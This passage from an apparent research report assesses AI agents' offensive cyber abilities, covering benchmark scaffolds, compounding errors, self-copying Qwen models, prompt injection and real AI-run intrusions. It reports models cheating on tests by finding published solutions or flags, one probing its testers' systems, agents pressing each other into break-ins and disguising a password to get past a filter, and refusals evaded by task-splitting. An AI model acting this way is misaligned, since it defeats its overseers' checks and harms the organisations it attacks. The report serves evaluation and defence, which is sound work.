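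Still, the larger scaffold effects mostly come from tests that gave some scaffolds more attempts or a bigger budget. Evidence from ordinary programming also suggests that the scaffold matters little. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in results, the model 2.7%, and the difficulty of the task 32%. For frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time, specialised engineering mainly seems to reduce the number of attempts and the cost, while a better model more often makes it possible to solve new tasks.

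### Cheating and familiar tasks

In all of these scores, an agent that produces the flag gets credit for carrying out the attack, but it may have looked up the answer. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, searched its old test records and found that models had used the internet to look up walkthroughs for capture-the-flag exercises.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how often models cheat by giving 22 of them 23 Cybench tasks and access to web search. They checked every record with a language model, an automatic search for suspicious actions and human reviewers. Without any instruction about cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once, and 37.1% of passes involved cheating. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when those passes were counted as failures. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks and cheated on eight of them. In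 nearly every case of cheating, the model searched the web for a published solution. Some models instead looked for the flag inside their own sandbox.

When a test allows cheating, the raw score can overstate a model's ability and the clean score can understate it. The clean score can be too low because the researchers counted a search for a solution as cheating even if it returned nothing useful, and because a model that cheats may also be able to solve the task honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them cleanly. After the researchers added a short instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across all models, the same instruction raised the rate of clean passes from 26.1% to 36.0%.

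A stricter instruction, which threatened automatic failure, reduced the share of passes that involved cheating to 5.9%. But eight models still had at least one such pass, and the number of runs in which models looked for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. These results come from one run per task under each instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

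Cheating can distort comparisons between scaffolds as well as between models. A scaffold with web search may beat one without it even if it adds no skill at attacking. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues deleted stored flags from their Cybench targets, but an agent with internet access could still find a published solution. Their sharing agents solved a cryptography exercise called failproof, while the models that Kouremetis and colleagues tested had no clean pass in 65 attempts. The sharing agents took 43 minutes and the other models had only 30, so extra time might explain the difference. Checking the records would settle whether the sharing agents looked up a solution.

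AISI, the British institute, saw the same behaviour in its own tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked tried to cheat, with no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Kouremetis and colleagues recorded attempts by the same model on 56.5% of tasks when they gave no instruction against cheating, so the rate depends heavily on the tasks, the rules and what testers count. Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when AISI asked them.

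In one case the cheating was also a containment problem. AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

Blocking the internet stops an agent from looking up a solution, but the model may still remember one from its training. Changing the flag does not prevent this, because the model can still remember how to break into the site. Dhakal and colleagues could not rule out that models remembered solutions to XBOW. Their newer models may have seen more material about the benchmark, so part of the 25-point gain may come from familiarity with it.

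Unpublished targets would give a cleaner measurement. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) used a private set of programming tasks and found no average advantage for either scaffold in two comparisons. But in one of them, which used Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's own scaffold scored 9 points lower than a neutral one on work in existing codebases and 24 points higher on contest problems. An assessor should therefore calculate the residual separately for each type of target that matters.

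### Small models may depend more on the scaffold

Nearly all of this evidence comes from large models, and there are reasons to expect small ones to behave differently. Happe and Cito note that researchers gradually replaced complex attack scaffolds with simpler ones as models improved. *Beyond the Model* (2026) finds a similar trend in programming, where the benefit of a complex scaffold generally shrinks as the model gets better. Weaker models should therefore gain more from a complex scaffold, but the same paper suggests that the weakest may gain little because they cannot use one reliably.

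*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (Probst, Happe and Cito, 2026) comes closest to a matched test of small attacking models. It tested privilege escalation, in which an agent starts with an ordinary user account on a Linux machine and has to gain full control of it. This is only one step in a complete attack. In a simple scaffold, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each solved one of 12 cases, counting the best of three runs. The researchers then added several aids to the scaffold, including retrieved documents, a checklist, and a step in which the model analyses each result before acting again.

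These additions alone helped the two models only a little. A one-line hint about where to look did no better on its own, adding one case for Llama and none for Qwen. With both the hint and the additions, each model solved eight of the 12 cases, as many as the much stronger GPT-4o solved in the simple scaffold with the hint. The better scaffold therefore added six or seven cases when the models had the hint but far fewer when they didn't, so no single number describes its contribution.

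Probst and colleagues point out that ordinary scanning tools can supply such hints. But every hint in their experiment was correct, while a real tool would also produce false leads. The models date from 2024, and the Llama model was a version already altered to remove its refusals. The simple scaffold was a basic security tool, not a plain coding agent, so the gain is not quite an architecture residual.

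Work outside security also suggests that small models' performance depends heavily on their scaffolds. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a study of command-line tasks, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B scored 43.1 in a scaffold made for small models and 25.0 in OpenHands, a general one. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found that the choice of scaffold mattered at every size from 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The best scaffold had a rule that interrupts a model when it keeps repeating itself. With that rule off, the smallest model produced nothing on eight of 18 tasks.

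The field lacks a test of a current small model, such as Qwen3.6-27B, in both a plain coding agent and a specialised attack scaffold, with equal budgets, unpublished targets and more than two or three runs. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) uses ten runs for each of 12 privilege-escalation scenarios kept out of the training data for its 4-billion-parameter model. But it trains the model further and does not isolate the scaffold's effect.

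Until such tests exist, an assessor should not assume that the 5 to 10 points measured for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 apply to a small model. The figure for a small model could be several times larger, or close to zero if the model cannot operate the scaffold.

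## Test complete attacks on networks and on other AI systems

Most of the scores so far come from single tasks, such as breaking into one practice website or taking control of one machine. An intruder in a company network has to complete many of these tasks in a row, so an agent that does well on each one can still fail at the whole attack. Tests of complete attacks are therefore more informative, although most researchers run them on undefended networks.

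### Small failures add up over a long attack

Suppose an attack has 32 necessary steps and the agent gets one try at each. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the agent completes the attack with probability p³². To complete the attack half the time, it needs p = 0.5^(1/32), or about 97.9% per step. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps completes only 3.4% of attacks. Scores of 90% and 97.9% look similar on a single-task test, but the higher-scoring agent completes about 15 times as many attacks.

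| Success rate per step | Finishes 32 steps, one try at each | Finishes 32 steps, up to two tries at each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 27% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 97.9% | 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

An agent can be wrong quite often and still complete an attack if it notices its mistakes and tries something else. Without that ability, it has to be almost perfect. But the agent can only try again if the target still allows it after the first failure, and a well-guarded network may not.

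The steps of a real attack also differ in difficulty. If the agent cannot do one step at all, the whole route fails, however reliable the agent is on the other steps. The formula helps in interpreting test results, but it can't predict how a particular attack will go.

### When repetition helps

An attacker can also repeat the whole attack. An agent with a 6% chance of success has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 independent attempts (1 − 0.94¹² ≈ 0.52). A success rate that looks negligible can therefore be a serious risk if the attacker can easily retry and nobody notices the failures.

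Repeated attempts are often not independent. *Tiny Enough to Break In* (You, Adavelly and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model by having it attack the services on a deliberately vulnerable practice machine. Over three runs, the model succeeded in 6 of 55 attempts, or 10.9%. If the attempts had been independent, it should have broken into five or six of the roughly 20 services at least once. Instead, it broke into the same two services in every run and failed on all the others.

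In both successful attacks, the target had an obvious way in that took only one step of reasoning. Elsewhere the model invented commands, chose tools that did not suit the service, misread their output, and repeated failed approaches in slightly different words. The researchers did not test the surrounding program without the model, so the model may have contributed nothing even to the two successes.

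Repeated attempts can still help an agent if it spreads them across different targets. If one target in ten has a flaw that the agent can exploit, trying 12 targets once each finds a weak one about 72% of the time, while trying one target 12 times achieves little more than trying it once. The same success rate is therefore more worrying to someone responsible for thousands of organisations than to the owner of one well-kept network.

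A target may also react to failed attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses pass@k only for targets that an attacker can reset, and pass@1 for those that earlier attempts can change, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures.

### Large open-weight models in simulated networks

In July 2026 AISI published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on short tasks and complete attacks. The 70 short tasks covered skills such as cryptography, attacking websites and working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 were meant for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest 8 for experts with ten years or more. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

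To test complete attacks, AISI used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network and has to take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and analysing unfamiliar software. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model generally had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

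GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the range, which is a longer test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI bases its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months on these two results. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that AISI places below the frontier for cyberattacks.

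Compounding predicts this pattern, but AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11. The record of completed steps doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of its plan.

The models also differed greatly in price. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about half the time. But if the model can't complete a required step, all 71 runs will fail at that step.

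Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested the newer Kimi K3 in the same range. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3 therefore got about 60% as far as the leading models on average but finished only about a sixth as often.

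If all 32 steps were equally hard, finishing one run in ten would take a 93.1% success rate per step, and finishing seven in ten would take 98.9%. With only ten runs, Kimi K3's true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. Finishing the range doesn't require the hardest skills. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs scripts in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

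Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, saw similar progress. According to its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on its multi-stage attack scenarios at the end of 2025, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one. Irregular suggests that open-weight models are now limited more by poor reliability over a long operation than by a lack of basic security knowledge.

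Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares this with nine of ten for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a similar but not identical test. The same article reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. The open-weight model was again much closer to the closed model on the short task of writing an attack than on the long task of completing a scenario, though the two comparisons involve different closed models.

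In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of cyber capability. That is at the upper end of AISI's range. The American standards agency NIST estimated a lag of about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times. These estimates come from different tests, so the difference between July and October doesn't show that open-weight models are falling behind. In May, Epoch AI had found an average lag of four months in general ability.

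All of these results come from large models. Kimi K3, for example, uses 104 billion parameters for every token, almost four times as many as Qwen3.6-27B has in total. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the general performance of the best models within a year. Nobody appears to have measured how long small models take to catch up at complete cyberattacks, but errors compound over the steps of an attack, which is a reason to expect a longer lag.

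The Last Ones also has no active defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt only uses up tokens. AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, which has endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for attacks) and no deliberately planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

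That is a much stronger result, but it comes from hosted models with their safeguards switched off. A configuration error in the range also let the models reach protected systems more directly than AISI intended, and neither people nor AI responded to the attacks. Automatic protection alone didn't stop the models in this test, but AISI didn't test what would happen if a security team saw the alerts and began disconnecting machines.

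### A small model that copies itself

The best evidence about complete attacks by small models comes from Palisade Research. In May 2026, Air and colleagues there tested whether a model could break into a server and install a working copy of itself. They used two isolated environments on a machine with graphics processors, one for the agent and its model and one for a website with a flaw.

The targets were deliberately easy. Each website had one simple flaw of a common type, no defensive software, and a server login stored where an intruder could find it. The prompt gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in and copy itself. The agent had to find the flaw, exploit it, and decide how to transfer and start the model. Once it controlled the server, it handed the copying to a second agent with an empty history so the context window would not fill up.

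The scaffolds were general coding agents with their approval prompts switched off, so the attacks used no specialised software. The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 59 | 31 | 26 | 124 |
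| Runs without a refusal | 48 | 31 | 25 | 47 |
| Found the website | 48 | 30 | 25 | 45 |
| Obtained a login | 28 | 27 | 10 | 34 |
| Logged in to the server | 28 | 26 | 9 | 31 |
| Gained full control | 28 | 25 | 9 | 30 |
| Located the model's files | 27 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Copied the files | 27 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Started the copy | 16 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Copy answered requests | 16 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. Counting its 11 refusals as failures lowers the rate to 27%, and counting refusals the same way lowers the 122-billion-parameter model's rate from 19% to 7%. The rate without refusals is more relevant to a determined attacker, because the refusals were inconsistent and an owner can train them out of an open-weight model, but the rate with refusals better describes what the unaltered model did when asked.

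The larger model did worse overall even though it gained control of the server slightly more often. Much of the shortfall came at the next step, because it launched the second agent in only half of the runs in which it controlled the server. Air and colleagues attribute most later failures to full context windows and transfers that timed out. Better scaffolding might prevent many of these failures.

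Testing only the break-in would have led to badly wrong conclusions about some models. Claude Opus 4 gained full control in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36 runs. It had improved mainly at the copying stages, where almost all of the older model's runs had failed.

Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, which also succeeded in 33% of runs without a refusal, but the two models' tasks differed slightly. GPT-5.4 could not copy its own parameters, which only OpenAI holds, so it had to install the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, a download of about 119 gigabytes. It also did the whole job in one session, without a second agent. The comparison shows that a small model can do this kind of work, but it is weak evidence that the two models are equally capable.

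The researchers then tested whether a copy could carry on the attack. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, and nobody intervened. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes and was still working when the researchers stopped it.

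This demonstration did not measure how often such chains succeed. In separate tests where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, 2 of 32 runs with the 122-billion-parameter model and 1 of 16 with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B produced a working copy. Both rates round to 6%, but the margin of error is wide because there were so few successes. The smaller model's true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

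A low success rate does not necessarily stop a self-copying system from spreading. The number of copies grows if each copy produces more than one other on average before someone shuts it down. At 6%, a copy would need to attack about 17 suitable targets to do this, and at 33%, just over three.

The main obstacle is probably the shortage of suitable targets. A target must be reachable, have a flaw the model can exploit, and have enough graphics memory and disk space to run the copy. Servers that already run language models are obvious candidates, but few machines on the internet meet all these conditions. The copies in the experiments also didn't have to find targets, because the researchers had arranged for each copy to reach the next target at the same address.

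A defender could also look for a very large transfer, a new model server or unusual use of the processors, but these are all normal in a company that works with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, so a team that needs days to notice an intrusion would be far too late.

### A live university network

Simulated networks contain only what their designers put in them. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) instead had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. One agent was ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers built in which a supervisor directs any number of other agents and a separate component checks their findings.

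The better of two ARTEMIS versions came second overall. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, while the winning professional submitted 13 valid findings. This version used a mixture of hosted models and cost about $59 an hour, close to the researchers' figure of $60 for a professional. A cheaper version that used only GPT-5 cost $18 an hour, which is the figure often quoted. It outscored half of the professionals, but only about 55% of its findings were valid.

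A specialised scaffold may help much more over ten hours in a large network than on a single exercise. In the network test, with GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, Codex 38.6 and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent 19.4. On the short Cybench tasks, ARTEMIS and CyAgent had scored almost the same with GPT-5, at 48.6% and 45.9%. However, each system had only one run in the network test, and Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes.

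ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that gave control of Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS reported two minor problems with the same system and moved on. It also sometimes mistook a failed login for a successful one. But its reliance on text helped it exploit an old server that the professionals' browsers would not open.

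Finding flaws in a real network is harder than following a planned route through a range, but it isn't a complete attack. Agents scored points for flaws of any kind, and none had to reach a particular database or stay hidden. The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The result is good evidence that agents built on hosted models can find real weaknesses at scale. It provides little evidence about whether they could exploit those weaknesses unnoticed, and the test didn't involve small models.

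### Attacks on other AI systems

An attacker may also find AI systems in the target's network, such as an assistant that can read company files, and can sometimes take them over with text alone. In prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a document, email or web page, and an agent that reads the text may follow them as if they came from its user. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* compares a hijacked agent to a pivot point inside the network, because the agent already has access to internal data and tools.

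Planted instructions can spread by themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a malicious text passed from one AI application to another through the documents they retrieved. The attack copied only text and used the models the victims were already running, so it avoided the main obstacle to copying a whole model, which is the need for suitable processors on every target.

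A model with tools may be easier to misuse than the same model in a chat window. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes experiments with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to do something it would normally refuse. One group of researchers found that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks 1.6 times as successful on average. A safety test of the model alone may therefore overstate how well the finished agent resists jailbreaks.

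Models can also carry out the jailbreaks. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each held ten-turn conversations with nine other models and tried to get them to answer 70 harmful requests. Three models, two of which were also among the targets, judged how harmful the answers were.

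The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the most harmful rating in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. If all pairings were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 9% per conversation would be enough to produce that figure across the 36 pairings.

The models varied widely, both as attackers and as targets. DeepSeek-R1 drew a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, partly because it kept revealing its strategy to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave way to at least one attacker on 90% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%. Conversation with an attacker made the targets more likely to comply. When the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the weakest target gave a maximally harmful answer only about 4% of the time.

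An attacking model does not have to be stronger than its target, and a very small one may be enough after specialised training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that attackers with 1 billion parameters have succeeded against much larger models. Success in these experiments meant getting the target to produce harmful text, not taking control of a computer, but the danger grows when the target can also take actions.

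Irregular tested AI agents that did routine office work in a simulated company. The agents ran on publicly available frontier models, and their instructions urged them to overcome obstacles but did not mention hacking. In one scenario, which involved no attacker, a user asked for information from a restricted document. When a second agent was denied access, the agent in charge pressed it to keep trying, and it eventually broke into the document system.

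In another scenario, a malicious user asked two agents to publish a post containing a password. The reviewing agent objected, but in some runs the writing agent persuaded it to agree. When a filter then blocked the post, the agents sometimes got it through by disguising the password, although the user had not told them to evade the filter.

The agents refused in most runs of this scenario. Irregular gives no success rates and doesn't name the models, so the experiments show that one agent can talk another into an attack but not how often this would happen. The experiments also used instructions that pushed the agents to persist. An organisation that relies on a second agent to check the first should test whether the checker keeps refusing during a long argument, because it may refuse at first and later agree.

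### An untuned test gives only a lower bound

A test under-elicits a model when it leaves some of the model's ability unused, for example because the instructions are poor, a tool is missing or the budget is too small. The model's score is then a lower bound on what it could achieve at the same task. An attacker who puts more effort into the system may do better with the same model.

Wei and colleagues measured how cheap such improvements can be. Their original agent, which used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 58% of 36 security exercises from a high-school competition at pass@1. Using one data-centre processor for eight hours, at a cost of less than $36, they raised that score by more than 40% in relative terms, to above 80%.

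The most effective method was to let the model revise its own instructions after each failure. Part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts, because the improved score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The score therefore applies to targets that an attacker can reset, not to a live network that reacts to the first failure.

Some improvements do carry over to a single attempt. The researchers also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs, without help from people or stronger models, and it then did better on exercises it had not seen. But longer training made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

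Lin and colleagues also found unused ability in ARTEMIS. They gave it hints of varying detail about four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed, and it found each one at least once. ARTEMIS could evidently exploit these flaws but had trouble recognising where to look. Better scanning or a human partner might fix this.

The main tests of open-weight models also probably underestimate what the models can do. AISI did not tune its set-up for these models and says that its results probably underestimate them slightly. Air and colleagues did not train their models for the task or optimise the scaffolds for any of them. With training or a better scaffold, the 27-billion-parameter model could therefore exceed 33%, even on the same easy targets.

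But success in the real world could be lower than a lower bound measured on one test. Better tuning would raise the success rate, while harder targets and active defenders would lower it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger for small models. Tests on open-source code can also overstate success. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful searches for flaws planted in such code and found that the model had drawn on remembered code in about 80% of those runs, an advantage it would lose on private software.

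Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts and the length of each run until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. Testers who cannot do that should publish their budget with the score, so that readers can judge how much further a patient attacker might get.

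## Compare test results with real attacks

A tester picks the targets, counts every attempt and keeps the records. Someone investigating a real attack usually has only the traces it left, and may never learn which model the attacker used or how many other targets the agent failed to enter. Since late 2025, companies and governments have described enough cases to establish that AI agents break into real organisations, but these cases provide much less evidence about how often agents succeed, and very little about small models.

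### An agent that found no way in

The most detailed record of an attacking agent comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking attacker used a DeepSeek model in Hermes Agent, an open-source scaffold, and sent it instructions through Telegram. The model ran on DeepSeek's own hosted service and could use a command line, a scanner, and FOFA, a search engine for internet-reachable software and devices.

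Unit 42 recovered the log of one session from 7 May 2026. The researchers found no instructions from the attacker after the first task, though some may be missing from the log. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 installations of Langflow, and identified one that ran a vulnerable version. But the attack also needed either automatic login or the identifier of a public workflow, and the target had neither.

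The agent then gave up on Langflow and looked for a flaw with more potential victims. It compared ten families of software by number of installations and checked which published attacks were most popular. It settled on n8n, a program for automating routine work, which FOFA listed about 647,000 times worldwide and 25,209 times in China. It sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese list, probed roughly 40 of them and found three vulnerable versions. The n8n attack needed an online form that anyone could use without logging in. One of the three targets had forms, but those forms all required a login. A wider scan found no usable form either, and the log ends there.

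The agent chose its own targets but compromised none of them. The same attacker did break into other systems, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and running commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming tool. Unit 42 classes those attacks as manual, but its report opens by calling all of the activity an "AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign". A reader who stops there could easily credit the agent with the 14 break-ins, which were a separate operation.

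The manual attack may still have involved some help from AI. The attacker had given Codex full access to the folders that held the attack code, but kept no chat logs, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what Codex contributed. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the attacker.

Unit 42 thinks the agent failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been open to the attack. The numbers give this some support. If 1% of the Chinese n8n installations had been exploitable, that would have been about 250 installations, but a random sample of 40 would still have had about a 67% chance of including none of them (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). The session is therefore only weak evidence that the agent would also have failed with more time.

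Two of Unit 42's other conclusions go too far. It calls the workflow a functional end-to-end attack capability, but the session ended before the agent had entered any system, so it did not test later stages such as moving through a network and taking data. Unit 42 also credits the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, but an ordinary scanner can check the versions of 40 servers just as quickly. The model's contribution beyond scanning was to read the results, rule out an attack that would not work, and choose another.

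### Agents that did get in

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them, according to Anthropic. The opening of BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) suggests that the group broke into all the organisations, although the article gives Anthropic's finding further down.

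Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in only a handful of times in each attack. The attackers overcame its refusals by splitting the job into small tasks that looked legitimate and presenting them as routine security testing. The percentage is hard to interpret because it doesn't measure how important each part of the work was. If people made the few decisions an attack depended on, the model could do 90% of the work and still be unable to finish alone. The model also sometimes invented passwords. Lin and colleagues saw a similar weakness when ARTEMIS mistook failed logins for successful ones.

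Unusually, the number of attempts is public for a campaign that began on 25 September 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that one person's agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The attacker used about $5,000 worth of DeepSeek and Claude Code, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per breach. The success rate was about 8%.

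The gap between that 8% and the 33% that Qwen3.6-27B achieved in Palisade's self-copying tests isn't evidence that agents do worse in real life, because the targets and the definition of success were different. Every Palisade target had a planted flaw, while many of the 1,200 websites may have had nothing the agents could exploit. Palisade also required the agent to produce a working copy of the model, which is much harder than breaching a site. In the real campaign, the attacker made up for a low success rate by trying many targets.

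Langflow was also the target in JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig described. It was apparently the first ransomware operation (an attack that holds a victim's data or systems hostage for payment) that an AI agent ran from start to finish. According to Ankura's summary, the agent got in through an older Langflow flaw that required no login, then copied a database, collected passwords and keys, and scanned the internal network. The DeepSeek agent had failed against Langflow with a newer flaw that depended on the target's settings, so the different outcomes don't necessarily mean that one agent was more skilled.

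Several of the most recent cases involve ARTEX, a penetration-testing program that combines a language model with a platform for finding and scanning targets. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* dates its release to July 2026. The FBI says attackers had begun using it by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline*. In some ARTEX intrusions, the attacker gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation, according to the FBI notice quoted in Human Events' *EU hit by cyber attack after FBI warning*. That figure describes only the faster intrusions, so it is not an average.

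The European Commission detected an attack on 22 October and confirmed on 19 November that the attackers had misused a publicly available AI tool. Its spokesperson did not name the tool, but Politico identified it as ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so some of the disruption came from the defence. At the time of the announcement, it had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, but the public record doesn't show how far the attackers got.

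### The Swiss and Italian warnings

In May 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) still described the scale of autonomous AI attacks as unclear (*Use of AI in vulnerability management*, 2026). On 24 November, it announced the first confirmed attacks on Swiss organisations in which attackers used AI agents. Every attack the NCSC knew of had succeeded (*Hot topics*, 2026).

CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* counts five attacks as of 26 November, four of them successful, so the 100% success rate in the headline of Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* is out of date. Three of the five attacks were on operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water suppliers. Moneycab's *Erste Cyberangriffe auf kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur mit KI-Agenten* reports that two of those three succeeded, and that the NCSC's director mentioned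 no major outages.

The Italian warning describes larger attacks but gives fewer numbers. CSIRT Italia, the national cybersecurity agency's incident response team, had observed campaigns in which autonomous agents took over many systems within hours. The bulletin, as quoted in Italpress' *L'ACN lancia l'allarme*, refers only to a "high number" of systems, which could mean dozens or thousands. The agents also wrote malicious code during the attacks to get past protective software. In one case, a coordinating agent divided the work among five specialised ones, according to IlSoftware.it's *Agenti AI offensivi, l'allarme di Italia e Svizzera*.

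Both warnings apply even if agents find no new kinds of flaw. Inside IT's account of the Swiss notice mentions default or easily guessed passwords and known software flaws, and CSIRT Italia stresses outdated systems. Such targets are more like the deliberately easy websites in Palisade's tests than like AISI's hardened range. A test on easy targets can therefore be quite realistic for an attacker who can look for easy victims, but it gives little evidence of what would happen to an organisation that has fixed those problems.

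### Few known cases involve small models

Claude and DeepSeek's hosted models are not small models. News coverage of the attacks in Brussels, Switzerland and Italy names the attack tools but generally not the models. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* points out that the four frameworks in the Italian warning each accept different AI models, so a tool's name is little help in identifying the model. One framework has DeepSeek in its name, but an attacker could have used it with a different model.

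*LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), from Sysdig, gives the clearest sign of someone building an attack agent around small models. It describes a tool that used a stranger's model server without permission in June 2026. The server ran Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware, which by default lets in anyone who can reach it. The tool requested at least seven models by name. Four were open-weight models. Three of these were small, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the fourth was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama with its refusals removed. The other three names belonged to commercial models that Ollama does not offer, and were apparently left over from an earlier set-up.

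The tool's design fits the research on supporting weak models. It splits an attack into narrow stages, from identifying software to extracting passwords, and each stage must return its answer in a fixed format. The tool has ready-made functions for tasks that a model often gets wrong. In one version, the model is only allowed to propose an attack, and a conventional program checks whether it worked. A validating tool of this kind would have removed most of the false alarms in Fort's tests.

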